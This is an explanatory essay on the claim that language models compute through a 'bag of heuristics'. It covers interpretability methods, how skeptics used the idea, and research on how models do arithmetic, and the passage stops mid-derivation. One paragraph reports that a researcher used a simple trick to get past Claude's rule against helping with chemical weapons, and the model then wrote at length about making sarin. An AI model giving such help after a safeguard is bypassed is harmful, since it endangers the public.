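# The Bag-of-Heuristics Argument for Doubting AI Capabilities

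## What is a bag of heuristics?

A *bag of heuristics* is a large collection of simple rules whose combined effects produce an answer, with no single procedure organizing them. Each *heuristic* responds to one pattern in the input and makes certain answers more likely, but it isn't right in every case. The phrase spread in AI research after *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reported that several language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) do arithmetic this way. Journalists and scientists have since cited the result as a sign that AI competence is shallow, and some readers also infer that they can set aside warnings about powerful AI.

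The word "heuristic" is neutral in the fields it came from. Psychologists use it for a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually works. In computer science, a heuristic can even be part of a procedure that always gives the correct answer. For instance, the route-finding method A* can use the straight-line distance to the destination to estimate the remaining distance. Because no road is shorter than the straight line, A* still always finds the shortest route.

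### Three programs for one small task

Suppose a program must decide whether a whole number is divisible by 6, and its training data are the numbers from 1 to 999.

One solution is *memorisation*, which means storing each question with its answer, as in a lookup table. The table needs 999 rows, of which 166 contain "yes". It is correct for every number in its range but has no entry for 1,002. If the program answers "no" whenever a row is missing, it will be right for five out of six new numbers but will never recognise a new multiple of 6.

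A *general algorithm* is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer for every input of its kind, whatever the size. Long division, for example, can test whether a number is divisible by 6. It starts with a remainder of 0 and goes through the digits from left to right. At each digit, it multiplies the remainder by 10, adds the digit, and keeps what is left over after dividing by 6. For 1,002 the remainders are 1, 4, 4, and 0, and the final 0 means that the number is divisible by 6. The same step works on a number with a million digits.

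A bag of heuristics for recognizing multiples of 6 below 1,000 could contain eight rules. One adds a point if the last digit is even, and the other seven each add a point for one particular digit sum (3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 or 21). Two points mean "yes". For example, 534 is even and its digits sum to 12, so it scores two points, which is correct because 534 is 6 × 89. No rule is reliable alone, since only one even number in three is a multiple of 6, and only about half of the numbers with a digit sum of 12 are. The bag has no rule for a digit sum of 24, so it gets 798, 888, 978 and 996 wrong. A learner might easily never pick up that rule, because those are the only four multiples of 6 below 1,000 with that digit sum.

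| | Lookup table | Bag of heuristics | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 999 rows; 9,000 more to cover four-digit numbers | 8 rules | one step, repeated for each digit |
| Multiples of 6 found, 1 to 999 | 166 of 166 | 162 of 166 | 166 of 166 |
| Multiples of 6 found, 1,000 to 9,999 | 0 of 1,500 | 1,177 of 1,500 | 1,500 of 1,500 |
| Multiples of 6 found, twelve-digit numbers | none | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | all |

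An examiner who stayed below 1,000 would see three near-perfect programs. The differences show up *out of distribution*, on inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. Even there the bag does not fail all at once. Many four-digit multiples of 6 have familiar digit sums, so it finds most of them. The digits of a twelve-digit number sum to about 54 on average, though, and no rule covers that. (Swap the seven digit-sum rules for one instruction, to keep adding up the digits until a single one remains and check for 3, 6 or 9, and the bag turns into a general algorithm.)

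Rules in real networks are messier than in the toy example. Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of overlapping rules, some of which don't activate on inputs that fit their pattern. A learned rule can also rely on something irrelevant. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an image classifier for skin lesions. Training photographs with a ruler in them more often showed malignant lesions, so the network learned to treat rulers as evidence of cancer. That heuristic works well on similar photographs but can mislead the network when a harmless mole appears next to a ruler.

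### World models

Critics often contrast heuristics with a *world model*, an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and changes, which a system can use to answer new questions about it. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can answer, with the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a lookup table of stored answers. A map of the planets can show which one is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their positions tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun became five percent heavier.

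Whether a system has a world model is partly a question of degree. It is also a separate question from whether the system runs on heuristics, because "world model" describes what a system represents and "bag of heuristics" describes how it computes. By these definitions, a collection of small rules could produce a usable world model.

### How a transformer scores the next token

To find out which kind of program a language model contains, researchers study how the trained network computes its outputs from its internal parts. This work is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and nearly all of it is on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

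A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which may be words, fragments of words or numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. "Colosseum", by contrast, takes four in a larger Llama model, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the residual stream. The model then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own output to the sum without overwriting what is already there. After $L$ layers the state at a given position is

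$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$.

*Attention* produces $a_k$ and moves information between positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next word at the position of "in", and attention brings information about the tower to that position. A position can receive information from earlier positions but not later ones.

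The contribution $m_k$ comes from a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately and consists of *neurons*. A neuron multiplies the current state by a set of learned weights and turns the result into one number, its activation. It also has a fixed output vector. The block adds up all these output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation:

$$m = \sum_n z_n v_n.$$

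At the end, the model compares the finished sum with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called its *logit*. A standard exponential formula converts the logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The model outputs one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because everything before that last step is addition, researchers can calculate how much a single neuron contributed to a token's score, or logit. Even small contributions add up quickly. If ten neurons each add 0.3 to a token's logit, that token becomes about twenty times as probable relative to its rivals. A neuron can therefore act as a heuristic that raises the scores of certain tokens when a particular pattern activates it.

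A neuron's direct push is only part of its effect, because the model rescales the sum at each layer and the neuron's output also feeds the layers above it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore need to test whether each neuron implements a single rule rather than assume it.

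### Probes, ablation and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations at some layer for many inputs, label each input (for example, as even or odd), train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new inputs. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer.

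A model may not use the information that a probe can extract from its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its training doesn't involve the model's original task. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers kept a linguistic property constant throughout the model's training data, so that it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

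A powerful probe may also learn to compute a property that the model does not. Given activations that merely identify the number 534, a large enough classifier could learn divisibility by 6 on its own and make the model look more capable than it is. As one safeguard, researchers train the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes, the simplest kind, and small for more complex ones. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too simple to find information that is there.

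Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network to see what stops working. Researchers set an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and rerun the model. If performance drops, the model needed that part for those inputs.

Ablation is very useful here because it would affect each of the divisibility programs differently. Deleting one row of the lookup table would make the answer wrong for one number. Deleting the bag's rule for a digit sum of 12 would make it miss 37 more multiples of 6, all with that digit sum, but it would still find the other 125 it found before. Disabling the algorithm's remainder step would cause wrong answers across the whole range. If a system is a bag of heuristics, removing a rule should therefore affect only the answers for inputs that match that rule.

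A null result is weaker evidence because some networks contain backup parts that become active when the usual part is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mention a study in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated part looked less than a third as important as it was. Zeroing an activation can also put the network in a state that no real input produces, and that state may cause the resulting failure.

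In *activation patching*, a more selective method, researchers replace an activation with one recorded on another input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the first prompt, then rerun the second with one of them swapped in. In one of the paper's examples, swapping in just the layer 20 state from the word "Tower" changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

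The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Moving an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether the part is *sufficient* to restore the right answer. The reverse swap tests whether the part is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. In one, the answer requires both part A and part B, so restoring A alone does not bring the answer back. In the other, either part is enough, so the answer survives when only A is broken. A matters in both circuits, but an experimenter who tried only one direction could miss it.

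Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. A swap between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the parts that handle the person, but not the parts that would push towards the name of a country in either case. The result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested. Interpretations can also vary with how researchers corrupt the prompt and measure the effect, as they did in experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

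Researchers use these interventions to identify a *circuit*, the subset of a network's parts that performs a particular task. They test the circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically account for only 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

Most such studies change one part at a time, so they can miss how parts combine, which matters for a theory that says separate pushes add up. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how large this gap can be. They took idealised parts connected by linear relations and considered every polynomial up to the third degree that might describe how the parts combine. Changing one part at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of that space of polynomials untested when there are two parts, and 71.4%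 when there are five.

The blind spot may matter less in practice than one would expect from those numbers. Kadu and colleagues changed two connected parts of a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the median run, altering the upstream part changed the downstream part's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call that result exploratory, and it covers one connection in one small model. To find out whether the pushes from any other pair of parts are independent, researchers have to change both parts and measure the result.

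## What do skeptics conclude from the findings?

In July 2024, "bag of heuristics" was a guess about how one small network played a board game. By April 2025, a newspaper columnist was using the phrase to explain how AI works in general. The idea now supports an argument popular with *capability skeptics*, who think AI systems are much less competent than their results suggest. Most of the writers who spread the phrase made weaker claims than that argument requires.

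### From a board game to language models

On 2 July 2024, jylin04 and other members of a training programme run by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda posted *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* on a research forum. They had studied Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The title is unqualified, but the students called the post an interim report. Their "best guess" was that the network worked out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm. They also warned that Othello-GPT might not resemble a typical language model, because it seemed much too large for its task and so had room to memorise many heuristics.

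Three months later Nikankin and colleagues applied the phrase to real language models, though only to their arithmetic. Some researchers used the phrase as praise. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, another forum post, declared that a bag of heuristics "is All You Need" and proposed that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in ways that never occurred in training.

The idea reached a wider audience in February 2025 through Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Mitchell asked whether large language models (LLMs) form causal, abstract representations that are easy to use for answering questions. Othello-GPT was the most widely cited evidence that they do.

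Mitchell had not been impressed at first. The original researchers could read the board from the network's activations only with a powerful probe, which might have done the work itself. She reconsidered when Nanda and collaborators read it with a simple linear probe at 99.5% accuracy, and she and some colleagues then tried to disprove that result and failed. So Mitchell accepted that the network represents the board and uses the representation to choose moves. Her remaining doubt was about quality. "If this conjecture is correct", she wrote of the students' report, then Othello-GPT is less like an orrery than like Ptolemy's epicycles, the ancient system of circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions fairly well. It would be inefficient and hard to adapt, for instance to a 10×10 board. (The larger board is a poor test. Othello-GPT has tokens only for the squares of the ordinary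 board, so it could not name a move on the new squares even if it had learned a perfect algorithm.)

Mitchell was more tentative about tasks other than Othello. She wrote that similar rules "likely" explained how transformers do arithmetic and plan routes, and that it was "possible" they also explained success at chess and mazes. She said that today's language models were clearly less brittle than older networks, and that their remaining brittleness was "possibly due to" heuristics on a much larger scale. She concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in LLMs, which is a weaker claim than saying that LLMs have none.

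### Christopher Mims's column

Christopher Mims brought the idea to Wall Street Journal readers in April 2025 in *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, whose headline continues "and It's Barely Thinking at All". He kept Mitchell's hedge when reporting her view, writing that "it seems possible" models develop gigantic bags of heuristics. Earlier in the article, though, he said in his own voice and without that hedge that today's AIs simulate intelligence by "learning an enormous number of rules of thumb", whereas people and animals build world models.

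Much of the column's evidence came from Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher at Harvard. Vafa and colleagues had trained a network on directions through Manhattan. It gave usable routes 99% of the time, but its implied map contained impossible streets, and its performance fell sharply when the team closed 1% of the roads. Mims presented this as a difference between people and "today's AIs", although the network had learned only from directions. He also inferred that the architecture of AI models is fundamentally limiting. However, IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* reports that in the same research, models trained on random moves formed a better picture of their environment than models trained on strategic play. At least part of the weakness therefore came from the training data.

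Mims calls AIs "patched-together Rube Goldberg machines", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated devices for simple jobs. The comparison fits the untidiness that researchers found, but it gets the structure wrong. Removing one rule from a bag of heuristics should spoil only some of the answers, whereas a single failure stops a whole Rube Goldberg machine because each part sets off the next.

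In another example, Mims wrote that, in some studies, models multiplied numbers in a certain range, such as 200 to 210, by different rules from those they used for other numbers. Nikankin and colleagues did find rules that respond to ranges of numbers. But these rules overlap, many of them act on the same problem, and the answer depends on their sum, whereas Mims's description suggests a separate method for each range.

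Mims also suggested that models need so much data because they must see "every possible combination" of words, images or board positions. Othello-GPT is a counterexample. It trained on 20 million games, but an Othello game can last as many as sixty moves, and the first ten alone allow more than 24 million sequences. Almost any complete game is therefore new to the network, yet its top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. A bag of heuristics can handle far more cases than were in its training data, because the same rules apply in new combinations.

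The column's forecast had the least support. Mims wrote that AIs from different companies were converging on a level of performance that "might be plateauing", and that heuristics might explain why. None of the interpretability studies he drew on had measured progress from one generation of leading models to the next. They examined how particular networks worked after training, which can't show what a larger or differently trained successor will do. (By May 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.)

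Mims still called current systems "undeniably impressive" and expected them to change people's lives. He also quoted Jacob Andreas, the MIT researcher whose scale of world models Mitchell used, on how understanding language models' limitations can help researchers improve them.

### Gary Marcus's separate case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reached a similar conclusion about language models in mid-2025, without using the phrase "bag of heuristics." In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defined a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things. By his account, an ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can head straight home. A chess program also has one because it stores the board and updates it after each move. Marcus argued that LLMs lack such models and rely on mimicry.

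Marcus's main evidence was how the models behaved. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, got o3, then a leading model from OpenAI, to play illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus also argued from the design of LLMs, saying that nobody can point to the place in an LLM that stores everything it has learned about a given person, as one could in a database.

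The chess games show that those models could not reliably follow a board, but they don't show whether the models had no representation of the board, a faulty one, or an accurate one that they sometimes failed to use. The argument from design is weaker, because information can be spread across a network and still be usable. Nanda's probes, for example, found an entire Othello board in a model's activations, though nobody had programmed one. Marcus acknowledged Othello as the one solid result for the other side, but he did not mention the students' follow-up, which would have helped him. His case does not depend on the heuristics studies being right.

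### How later writers used the idea

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025) made an equally broad claim in a more cautious tone than Mims. It suggested that today's generative AIs "appear to learn" bags of heuristics instead of world models, "at least so far as we know". Its evidence also came from the Othello and Manhattan networks, which it treated as LLMs.

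The article compared researchers to the blind men in the parable who each touch one part of an elephant. It claimed that researchers who look for a coherent Othello board inside a model find only "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there". That is wrong for Othello, because simple probes could read nearly every square correctly. The students described a patchwork in the rules that compute the board, not in the board itself. The article confused what a system represents with how it computes.

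Quanta's conclusion was also milder than Mims's. The writer granted that huge numbers of heuristics can do a lot, and presented world models as a way to make AI more robust. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that such models would emerge from training on video and simulations as well as text, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted a new architecture. On this view, heuristics are a problem that laboratories are trying to solve, and nobody yet knows whether the laboratories will succeed.

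Some popular writing in 2026 dropped the remaining hedges. In August a Chinese article by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, cited the Manhattan result and explained it by saying that large language models lack the mental map people use to play out different scenarios. The article thus applied a study of one specialised network to large language models as a whole. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, apparently about the same research, also extends the finding to "even the best-performing large language models". In October, Hulick's (2026) *These 5 quirks reveal how AI doesn’t think like we do* used a Rube Goldberg machine as its lead illustration.

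Specialists were more careful about how far the findings apply. For Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a journalist interviewed critics and defenders of *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. All of them accepted that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest systems, whose inner workings are trade secrets.

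The critic Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University still suspects that reasoning models use something close to a bag of heuristics. His working hypothesis is that they do "approximate retrieval", somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning, and that most of the time they "probably are not learning the algorithm". He doubts the usual explanation of the models' success but doesn't deny that they succeed, and when asked about the mathematical proof from OpenAI, he said that "we are in wondrous times".

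### Mitchell's view in 2026

Mitchell's position has moved away from heuristics and towards the difficulty of knowing what AI systems do. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she argued that whatever world models LLMs may have, "if any", they "are not like ours". She based this on the models' strange errors and uneven abilities, rather than on anything researchers had seen inside a network. The journal subtitled the essay "The Dangerous Unknowns at the Heart of LLMs", but Mitchell wrote in her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"* that she had proposed the calmer "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

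Mitchell's fullest recent account is an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* The phrase "bag of heuristics" does not come up. Mitchell described AI as an alien kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. She also said she would never have imagined that training on human language and images could take AI as far as it has.

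The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, reminded Mitchell of a remark from about five years earlier that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. She replied that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything", especially in mathematics. This matters for the skeptics' argument because researchers can't show that a model fails outside its training conditions without knowing what those conditions were, and outsiders usually don't know them for the leading models.

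They also discussed the unit distance problem, a geometry question that OpenAI's model had solved in May by joining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell called that creative, but said "who knows" how the model did it, because researchers can't look inside these systems very well. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability will eventually explain what models can and can't do, but thinks that nobody has yet worked out the right way to do it. That view would be hard to reconcile with a belief that a few circuit studies had settled how the leading models think. Mitchell remains doubtful that success in mathematics will spread to less well-defined work, and compared that success to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

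### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out the whole skeptical argument. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

1. Language models work by adding up many narrow rules.
2. This is also true of *frontier models*, the most capable ones that exist.
3. Narrow rules fail under conditions unlike those of training.
4. Human minds work differently, by means of general models of the world.
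5. AI capabilities will therefore stall, and people can discount the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The last step contains two conclusions, and someone could easily accept one without the other, so the table separates them.

| | Mitchell | Mims | Quanta (2025) | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models use many narrow rules | likely, for some tasks | yes | apparently | blames mimicry instead |
| Frontier models do too | possibly | yes | apparently | says all LLMs lack world models |
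| The rules fail in new conditions | yes, if novel enough | yes | yes | says LLMs do |
| Human minds work differently | partly; people probably use both | yes | yes | yes |
| Capabilities will stall | does not claim this | "might be plateauing" | does not claim this | sees diminishing returns for LLMs |
| Catastrophic risk can be discounted | not on this evidence | does not discuss it | does not discuss it | no |

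Marcus's claim about stalling, from Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, applies to LLMs. He thinks AI of a different design could still achieve a great deal.

As the bottom row shows, nobody in the table concludes from the heuristics findings that catastrophic risk is small. Mims comes closest, because he contrasts the findings with bold forecasts by Sam Altman of OpenAI and others. A reader who assumes that AI can be dangerous only if those forecasts come true might also dismiss warnings of catastrophe. Mims does not make that assumption, and it needs a separate argument.

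Mitchell thinks people take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she attributed this to science fiction and objected to descriptions of AI systems as devious or scheming. Her objection is to treating software as a person, and it would apply equally to a system that ran on perfect general algorithms. She also said she worries "quite a bit" about AI's downsides. One of her examples was the old fear that people would trust these systems too much and hand over control to them.

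Marcus starts from the skeptics' premises but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his essay on world models, he argued that relying on LLMs without explicit models is "literally putting our lives at risk". His example was Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which had a hidden instruction not to help anyone make chemical weapons. The safety researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick got around the instruction, and the model produced page after page about making the nerve agent sarin. Marcus blamed the model's inability to connect the words of its instructions to what they were about. Whether or not he is right about the cause, an unreliable system can still give someone dangerous help.

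Marcus has made the same point about larger stakes, writing in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that he would not want to entrust "the future of humanity to such a system". According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he believes generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, however, he and Altman both urged politicians to take the technology seriously and consider regulating it.

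## How do language models do arithmetic?

The skeptics' argument starts from the claim that language models work by adding up many narrow rules. Most of the direct evidence comes from arithmetic, where researchers can list every question of a given kind and know every right answer. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and the versions of Llama 3 (2024) with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models no extra training in arithmetic, to see what ordinary training on text produces.

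Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =". The two numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and the answer had to fit into a single token, which capped it at 1,000 for Llama 3 and 520 for the older models. For division, only the whole-number part of the answer counted, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 was 11. The models had to answer without writing out any steps, so the study tested something like mental arithmetic.

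Llama 3 8B was good at this. It got 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Pythia managed 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions. (Its 75% on division is less impressive than it looks, because half of the division problems have the answer 0.)

### Finding the neurons that matter

To find the circuit for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching on problems that the model got right. While Llama 3 8B processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one MLP block or one attention head with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If that part matters, the swap should make 158 less probable and 38 more probable. They scored each part by the average of the two relative changes,

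$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right],$$

where $P$ is the probability of an answer before the swap and $P^*$ is its probability afterwards.

The parts with high scores suggest that the model does arithmetic in stages. The first MLP block adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, for example, and another for numbers that end in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication takes 20. In the second half of the network, the MLP blocks at the equals sign turn this information into an answer. A linear probe could read the answer reliably only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

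To check that these parts were sufficient, the researchers replaced the activations of everything else with averages over all the arithmetic prompts. They then measured how close the right answer's logit came to the highest logit, on a scale where 0 stands for a network made entirely of averages and 1 for the intact model. This score, called *faithfulness*, averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. On a single problem, a score of 0.96 means that the right answer's logit was slightly below the highest, so the average isn't the share of problems the circuit solves.

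That circuit still included every MLP block, and therefore most of the model, so the next step was to patch neurons one at a time. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5% of the layer) were enough to keep faithfulness high and the answers correct. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operator. For an average pair of operators, 54% of the neurons that appear in either operator's set appear in both.

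These numbers are evidence against plain memorisation. There are 90,601 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 300, about 28 for every neuron in the set, so the model can't use a separate neuron for each problem.

### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues drew a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and shaded each point by how active the neuron was on that problem. Many of the grids showed simple shapes, such as a diagonal band for sums within a certain range. The researchers also worked out which answers each neuron's output vector favours. They ended up with five families of heuristics:

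| Family | Example of what activates the neuron | Some answers it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a sum between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | a difference divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Digit pattern | a sum with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical numbers | subtracting a number from itself | 0 |
| Several results (division only) | a quotient from a small, unrelated set | 4, 5, 7 |

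The neurons in these examples all respond to both numbers and directly raise the logits of suitable answers. Other neurons respond to only one number. For instance, one in layer 17 is active when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. It is hard to predict the answer from one number alone, and later neurons often take such a neuron's output as input. So some rules supply information to others, and the rules don't all work in parallel.

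An automated procedure compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule applied to, say, 5,000 problems, the procedure took the 5,000 problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect and checked how many fitted the rule. It counted 60% or more as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule.

The 60% standard is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to sums between 240 and 270 would almost never reach 60% for that rule by chance. But "the first number is even" applies to about half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would still score about 50%. So the 91% probably includes some neurons that follow their rule only loosely.

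The researchers also chose the families themselves after looking at the grids. They name this as a limitation, because people may impose their own categories on a network. They recognised no pattern in the other 9% of the neurons, which might follow rules that nobody has thought of.

### How the rules produce 158

One neuron active on "226 − 68 =" is number 12,439 in layer 24. It responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all 31 numbers in that range. It does little to distinguish the correct answer, 158, from the other 30.

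Other neurons have to do that. The next two rules are illustrative, though the researchers looked for rules of both kinds. Suppose some neurons favour results ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both this rule and the range rule. Suppose others favour results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules, because 168 leaves no remainder and 178 leaves a remainder of 1.

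The network adds up scores rather than eliminating candidates, so a number that satisfies only two of the three rules remains a possible answer. If each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number it favours, 158 gets 3 points, while 44 other numbers between 0 and 1,000 get 2 points and hundreds more get 1. If all the numbers started with equal logits, 158 would have the highest score but a probability of only about 1%, because so many other numbers have similar scores. Many overlapping neurons can make the top-scoring number much more probable. If each rule has ten neurons and each neuron adds 0.5, every rule adds 5 points instead of 1, and the probability of 158 rises to about 76%.

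### What breaks without the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by setting to zero all the neurons for one type of rule, such as rules that apply when the first number is even. They compared the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fitted the type with its accuracy on 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fitted. For most types, it fell less on the other problems.

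As with the divisibility programs, this selective damage is evidence that the model uses a bag of heuristics rather than a general algorithm, so this test is probably the most informative in the study.

Accuracy didn't fall further partly because some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule, so removing them makes no difference there. Several other types of rule also apply to each problem, and these still favour the right answer.

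The researchers therefore also removed several types at once. For each problem, they listed the rules that applied to it and switched off the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This held in all four models, and in Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So a neuron's rule predicts which problems it matters for. The test reveals less about how the neurons work together, because a neuron whose rule doesn't apply is presumably barely active on that problem, and removing a barely active neuron has little effect in any kind of network.

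To find out why the model makes mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which suggests that the failures didn't come from gaps in the bag, like the multiples of 6 whose digits sum to 24 in the toy example. But those neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker, either because the neurons were less active or because their output vectors promoted that answer less. The difference was small and the sample was only 100 problems, so this explanation is tentative. It also leaves out the push towards wrong answers, which matters just as much to which token ranks first.

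### How the rules develop during training

A model might first learn some other method of arithmetic, then replace it with a bag of heuristics later in training. The researchers could check this because Pythia's developers published snapshots of the model from throughout its training. They started with the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic by Pythia's standards, at step 23,000 of 143,000, and examined another every 10,000 steps.

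The final set of rules built up gradually. On average, the neurons that already had their final roles accounted for 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at the time. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so Nikankin and colleagues consider a competing algorithm unlikely. But Pythia does arithmetic poorly even at the end of its training, so its development may not show how Llama 3 came to get 97% of additions right.

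They also inferred that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Their comparison of models gives some reason to doubt that the architecture must change. Pythia-6.9B solves 30% of the additions and Llama 3 8B solves 97%, although both are transformers of similar size and both rely on a bag of heuristics according to the same tests. Evidently, a transformer can be much better at addition while still relying on a bag of heuristics. The researchers suggest that size and newer training methods gave Llama 3 70B a more sophisticated bag.

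### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers analysed a *replacement model* instead. They trained it to imitate Claude's MLP blocks with 30 million *features*, units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in Claude itself.

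This partly addresses the worry about human categories, because the features were learned in training rather than taken from a list of expected rules, though the researchers still labelled and grouped them by hand.

They found that the model computes the sum along parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough estimate is off by 3, but any estimate within 4 of the right answer would lead to the same result. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that the model has neither memorised a huge table of sums nor learned to follow the longhand method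 taught in school.

It has memorised something smaller. The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in the addition table for single digits. A single unit for "the last digits add up to 5" might seem more economical, but a standard neuron can't compute that in one step. Before its threshold, its activation is a sum of one part that depends on the first digit, $f(a)$, and one that depends on the second, $g(b)$. Suppose the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so that both sums of parts are positive. Regrouping them gives

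$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].$$

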